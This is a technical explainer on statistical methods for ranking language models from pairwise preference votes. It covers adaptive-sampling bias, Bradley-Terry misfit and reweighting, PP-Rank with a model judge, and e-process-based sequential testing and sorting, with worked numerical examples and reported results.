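An average from adaptively chosen comparisons can be wrong even if every vote is honest. Suppose people prefer a new model to an old one exactly half of the time. An evaluator collects two votes, drops the new model if it loses both, and otherwise collects two more. The new model loses both with probability ¼, which leaves it with a win rate of zero. It wins one with probability ½ and ends with 50% on average, and it wins both with probability ¼ and ends with 75% on average. Its expected win rate is

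¼ × 0 + ½ × 0.50 + ¼ × 0.75 = 0.4375

instead of 0.50. Further votes dilute early good luck, but early bad luck ends the sampling and nothing corrects it.

Ordinary significance tests have the same weakness, which is why Saxena and colleagues found more false positives with Double Thompson Sampling than with uniform sampling. Adaptive choice doesn't always improve precision either. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) found that uniform sampling sometimes outperformed more adaptive rules on synthetic test data, even with methods designed for sequential use.

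Developers can add another bias by choosing which version of a model to release. They may test several private versions on Arena and release the one with the highest score, though part of its lead is probably luck. Arena disputed a claim that such testing could add over 100 points in its reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of the site. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, and expects fresh votes to remove it. Arena now marks such a score as preliminary until the released model has enough new votes.

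### The same preferences can give different rankings

A larger sample reduces the biases above, but not the bias that arises when preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 90% of the time. No Bradley-Terry scores reproduce all three numbers, because under the model the first and last imply that A beats C about 93% of the time. Software will still find the best-fitting scores, but those scores depend on how often each pair appears in the data.

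The following scores are those that an unlimited number of votes would give under two sampling policies, with C's score set to zero.

| Share of votes (A–B, A–C, B–C) | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one third each | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0 | B |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 1.26 | 0.95 | 0 | A |

With equal shares, B ranks first because it beats C by a wide margin. If the site concentrates on the two leading models, their direct comparisons dominate the fit and A ranks first, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

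Chiang and colleagues correct for this by weighting each vote by one divided by the probability of drawing that pair. Under the second policy, 10,000 votes include about 8,000 on A–B, each weighted 1.25, and about 1,000 on each of the other pairs, each weighted 10. Every pair then counts as about 10,000 votes, and B returns to first place. Since July 2025, Arena has used an improved scheme that weights battles in inverse proportion to how often they appear.

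Weighting makes the scores less precise, because chance errors in the rarely sampled pairs also count ten times. By a common rule of thumb, these 10,000 weighted votes are as informative as about 4,200 equally weighted ones. Arena reported wider confidence intervals and more ties after the change. A is still the Condorcet winner, so the correction doesn't make B better in every sense. The corrected scores no longer depend on the sampling policy, but they still depend on which models are on the list.

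### Adding a language model as judge

Sargent and colleagues' method, PP-Rank, keeps these weights and recovers some of the lost precision with cheap predictions from a language model judge. The judge predicts people's preferences on a large set of prompts that nobody has rated, and PP-Rank then uses human votes to correct the judge's bias.

Suppose the judge predicts that people will prefer A to B on 66% of the unrated prompts. On the prompts that people rated, the judge's average is 65% and the human average is 60%, so the judge overrates A by five points. The corrected estimate is 66 − 5 = 61%. If the judge and the voters tend to agree prompt by prompt, this estimate has less random error than the human average alone. PP-Rank also multiplies the judge's contribution by a factor λ, which is estimated from the data and approaches zero if the predictions are useless.

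Sargent and colleagues tested PP-Rank on ten language models, with 10,000 votes and 30,000 unrated prompts in each run. The prompts and answers were real, but the votes came from a reward model, a program that scores answers. The next table shows how often nominal 90% confidence intervals contained the true difference between two models' scores under each sampling policy. It gives this coverage for the worst of the 45 pairs.

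| Sampling policy | Unweighted votes | Weighted votes | PP-Rank | Reduction in squared error from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly pairs among the top five | 40% | 88% | 88% | 36% |
| Mostly pairs with close scores | 50% | 87% | 88% | 33% |
| Chiang and colleagues' rule | 88% | 88% | 87% | 30% |
| Leading models more often, as at Arena in 2025 | 72% | 88% | 88% | 34% |

Without weights, the intervals failed badly under every policy except Chiang and colleagues' nearly uniform one. Intervals based on the judge alone had zero coverage for the worst pair under all four policies.

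In another test, the goal was to certify the best model and rule out the other nine with 10,000 votes. Uniform sampling succeeded in 38% of 200 runs. A policy that concentrated on models that had not yet been confirmed or ruled out as the best succeeded in 52%, and adding the judge raised this to 74%. These results strongly support combining adaptive choice with a correction, but the judge and the simulated voters were all AI models, which may agree with each other more than they do with people.

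The judge can also reduce the cost of running expensive models, because the platform can select them less often and still get the same precision. In a synthetic test with four models priced from $0.07 to $40 per million tokens (units of text), the saving was 53% with a perfect judge, 14% with a mediocre one and almost nothing with a useless one. The number of human votes stayed at 5,000, so a test that spends mainly on human votes would save much less.

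PP-Rank does not require a correct Bradley-Terry model or equal sampling, but every pair must keep a minimum chance of selection, and the platform must know the selection probabilities. RUCB usually fails the first requirement because it gives most pairs a probability of zero at any given step, which no weight can correct. Late votes are less of a problem, since the platform knows the probability when it sends out the pair and can apply the weight whenever the vote arrives. The guarantee holds only for an evaluation time chosen beforehand, so an evaluator who watches the results and stops when they look convincing loses it.

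### Two running bets on each pair

*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) removes that restriction with **e-processes**. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that behaves like a gambler's wealth. It starts at 1 and grows when the bets succeed. If the claim under test is false, the bets have no advantage, and the wealth is unlikely ever to become large.

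Each pair has two e-processes, one for the claim that A is better and one for the claim that B is better. The size of the bet is a number ν between ½ and 1. If all prompts have their normal chance of selection, a vote for A multiplies the evidence for A by 2ν and the evidence for B by 2(1 − ν). A vote for B does the reverse. With ν = 0.6, the factors are 1.2 and 0.8, and four votes change the evidence as follows:

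| Vote | Evidence for A | Evidence for B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| A | 1.44 | 0.64 |
| B | 1.15 | 0.77 |
| A | 1.38 | 0.61 |

The comparison stops when either number reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted error probability. For α = 0.05 the threshold is 20, and reaching it takes at least 17 votes with this bet.

If A is not better than B, at most half of the votes favour A, so the expected factor for A is at most ½ × 1.2 + ½ × 0.8 = 1. By Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability, the evidence for A then has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This bound covers the whole sequence of votes, so the evaluator can check the evidence after every vote.

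In practice, ν depends on the win rate so far. It is 0.7 whether A has won 70% or 30% of the earlier votes. The method caps ν below 1 because the win rate after a single vote is 0 or 1, and with a bet of ν = 1, one contrary vote would permanently reduce the evidence to zero.

If people prefer A 60% of the time and the bet is 0.6 from the start, the evidence takes about 150 votes to reach 20. Wang and Ding's stopping test typically needs about 860 votes for the same gap, but it doesn't require the evaluator to know the right bet. At a win rate of 51%, even the ideal bet takes about 15,000 votes. If people prefer each model equally often, the comparison has at least a 90% chance of never stopping.

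### Choosing the prompts

Some prompts separate two models better than others. Suppose a test has two equally important prompts, and people prefer A's answer 90% of the time on the first and 60% on the second. The overall win rate is 75%, so the ideal bet is ν = 0.75. To gather evidence for A as fast as possible, the evaluator should draw prompt x with probability

q(x) ∝ p(x) · (ν / (1 − ν))^π(x)

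where p(x) is the prompt's normal share and π(x) is the chance that people prefer A on it. Here ν / (1 − ν) is 3, and 3^0.9 and 3^0.6 are about 2.69 and 1.93, so the shares are 58% and 42%.

Choosing prompts that favour A could make A look better than it is, so each vote also multiplies both e-processes by p(x)/q(x). A vote for A multiplies the evidence for A by 1.5 × 0.50/0.58 = 1.29 on the first prompt and by 1.5 × 0.50/0.42 = 1.79 on the second. Winning on the easier prompt therefore counts for less. The number of votes needed to reach 20 falls from about 23 to about 21, a modest gain even with perfect knowledge of the prompts.

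The evaluator doesn't know which model is better, so the method mixes the best distribution for A with the best one for B, in proportion to the evidence so far. After the four votes in the table above, the distribution for A would have a weight of 1.38/(1.38 + 0.61), or 69%. The method also draws some prompts at their normal rates. A language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, estimates π(x) from the text of the prompts and the earlier results. Bad estimates slow the test but don't raise the error probability above α, because the factor p(x)/q(x) corrects for whatever distribution the method used.

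Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found that this choice of prompts needed fewer votes than random prompts in 57% to 59% of trials, depending on the dataset. Five alternatives beat random prompts in at most 54% of trials, and usually in fewer than half. Picking the prompts on which people's preferences seemed most uncertain did worst, at 12% to 38%, because near-even votes provide little evidence about which model is better.

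### Sorting with a variable error allowance

To rank many models, a sorting algorithm such as merge sort or quicksort chooses which pairs to compare, and each comparison starts a new pair of e-processes at 1. The method allows a larger error probability α for pairs that seem likely to need many votes, and takes into account that misordering two nearly equal models does little harm. Raising α from 0.05 to 0.20 lowers the threshold from 20 to 5 and reduces the number of votes by almost half. A small pilot sample can provide the estimates needed to choose α for each pair.

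If the error probabilities across all possible pairs sum to at most δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ the method produces the ranking that the sorting algorithm would have reached with perfect verdicts. This does not require a Bradley-Terry model or even transitive preferences, although if preferences contain cycles, the ranking depends on which pairs the algorithm requests. For 46 models and δ = 0.05, dividing δ equally among the 1,035 pairs raises the threshold from 20 to 20,700 and the number of votes per pair more than threefold. With α = 0.05 for each comparison, as in the experiments with a fixed allowance, merge sort could make up to 213 comparisons, with up to about 11 wrong verdicts on average.

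### Seven to 22 per cent of the stored votes

All the experiments with real data replayed existing answers. Two of the three datasets contain votes from Chatbot Arena. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used one, with 140,000 votes, to rank 46 models. The other, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has 16,000 votes and 19 models. The third dataset, UltraFeedback, has 63,000 comparisons of 17 models, but Chiang and colleagues describe its preferences as synthetic approximations of human ones.

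The first figure in each cell below is the ranking's average agreement with the stored votes (a random order scores 50%). The second is the share of the votes that the method used.

| Method | Arena | PPE | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quicksort, variable α | 61.0%, 9.7% | 59.3%, 21.8% | 74.7%, 6.8% |
| Merge sort, variable α | 60.1%, 9.7% | 58.3%, 21.7% | 74.5%, 7.6% |
| Quicksort, fixed α | 61.9%, 15.0% | 58.4%, 29.7% | 74.9%, 11.5% |
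| Merge sort, fixed α | 60.8%, 14.4% | 59.2%, 28.1% | 75.0%, 12.2% |
| Active Ranking | 59.8%, 72.9% | 57.4%, 51.8% | 65.4%, 64.8% |
| Bradley-Terry | 62.6%, 100% | 59.8%, 100% | 75.0%, 100% |

Active Ranking, which estimates each model's overall win rate and stops when the confidence intervals separate, used far more votes and produced worse rankings. The variable allowance used roughly a quarter to two fifths fewer votes than a fixed one. The loss of quality is small on UltraFeedback but larger than it looks on the Arena data, because the full Bradley-Terry ranking there is only 12.6 points better than a random order. Quicksort with a variable allowance loses 1.6 of those points, and merge sort loses 2.5.

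Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues fitted the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes but omitted an important baseline, fitting it to a random 10% or 20% of them. A ranking from such a sample might also come close to the full ranking, so the results don't show how much of the saving comes from choosing pairs and prompts adaptively.

The "budget" in these results is the number of stored votes, which the method does not have to plan for. On PPE, every pair has fewer than 100 votes, but a comparison with α = 0.05 finishes within 100 votes on average only if one model wins at least about 62% of the time. Many comparisons there probably ran out of votes before reaching the threshold, which would help explain why only 86% of the verdicts in the separate pairwise test were correct.

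The method suits a paid test with its own list of prompts better than a public site, where visitors write the prompts themselves.

### When the money runs out

An evaluator can stop an e-process at any moment, including when the budget is spent, without raising the error probability. But as with any fixed-confidence method, the evaluator may not have a verdict by then. If A has won 58 of 100 votes and the bet was 0.6 throughout, the evidence for A is only 3.3. If the sort is also unfinished, the evaluator has several separate lists instead of one ranking.

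Judges working simultaneously create a further difficulty, because the bet, the prompt probabilities and the next pair all depend on earlier answers. An evaluator can keep the bet and the prompt probabilities fixed for a batch of votes, though the method then learns more slowly. The error guarantee still holds if the order in which the votes are processed doesn't depend on which system won.

A partial ranking avoids the problem of the unfinished sort. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also uses e-processes for pairs of models, but its method, SERPANT, limits the chance of making even one false claim across all the pairs. This limit holds whenever the evaluator looks at the results, even though SERPANT samples adaptively and drops comparisons along the way. SERPANT can leave undecided pairs unordered, so if the money runs out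 early, the evaluator can still report every verdict reached so far, though there may be few.

Roy, Ren and Yu (2026), in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, instead fix the number of comparisons in advance and try to learn which model is best for each kind of prompt. Their method draws pairs according to how uncertain the results are. It doesn't need to update after every answer, so it also works with batches. Like PP-Rank, it corrects for preferences that the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit. On three existing datasets of language-model comparisons, it found the best models with fewer comparisons than uniform sampling. It always returns a choice at the end of the budget, but its guarantee covers the expected loss in quality, not whether any particular choice is right.
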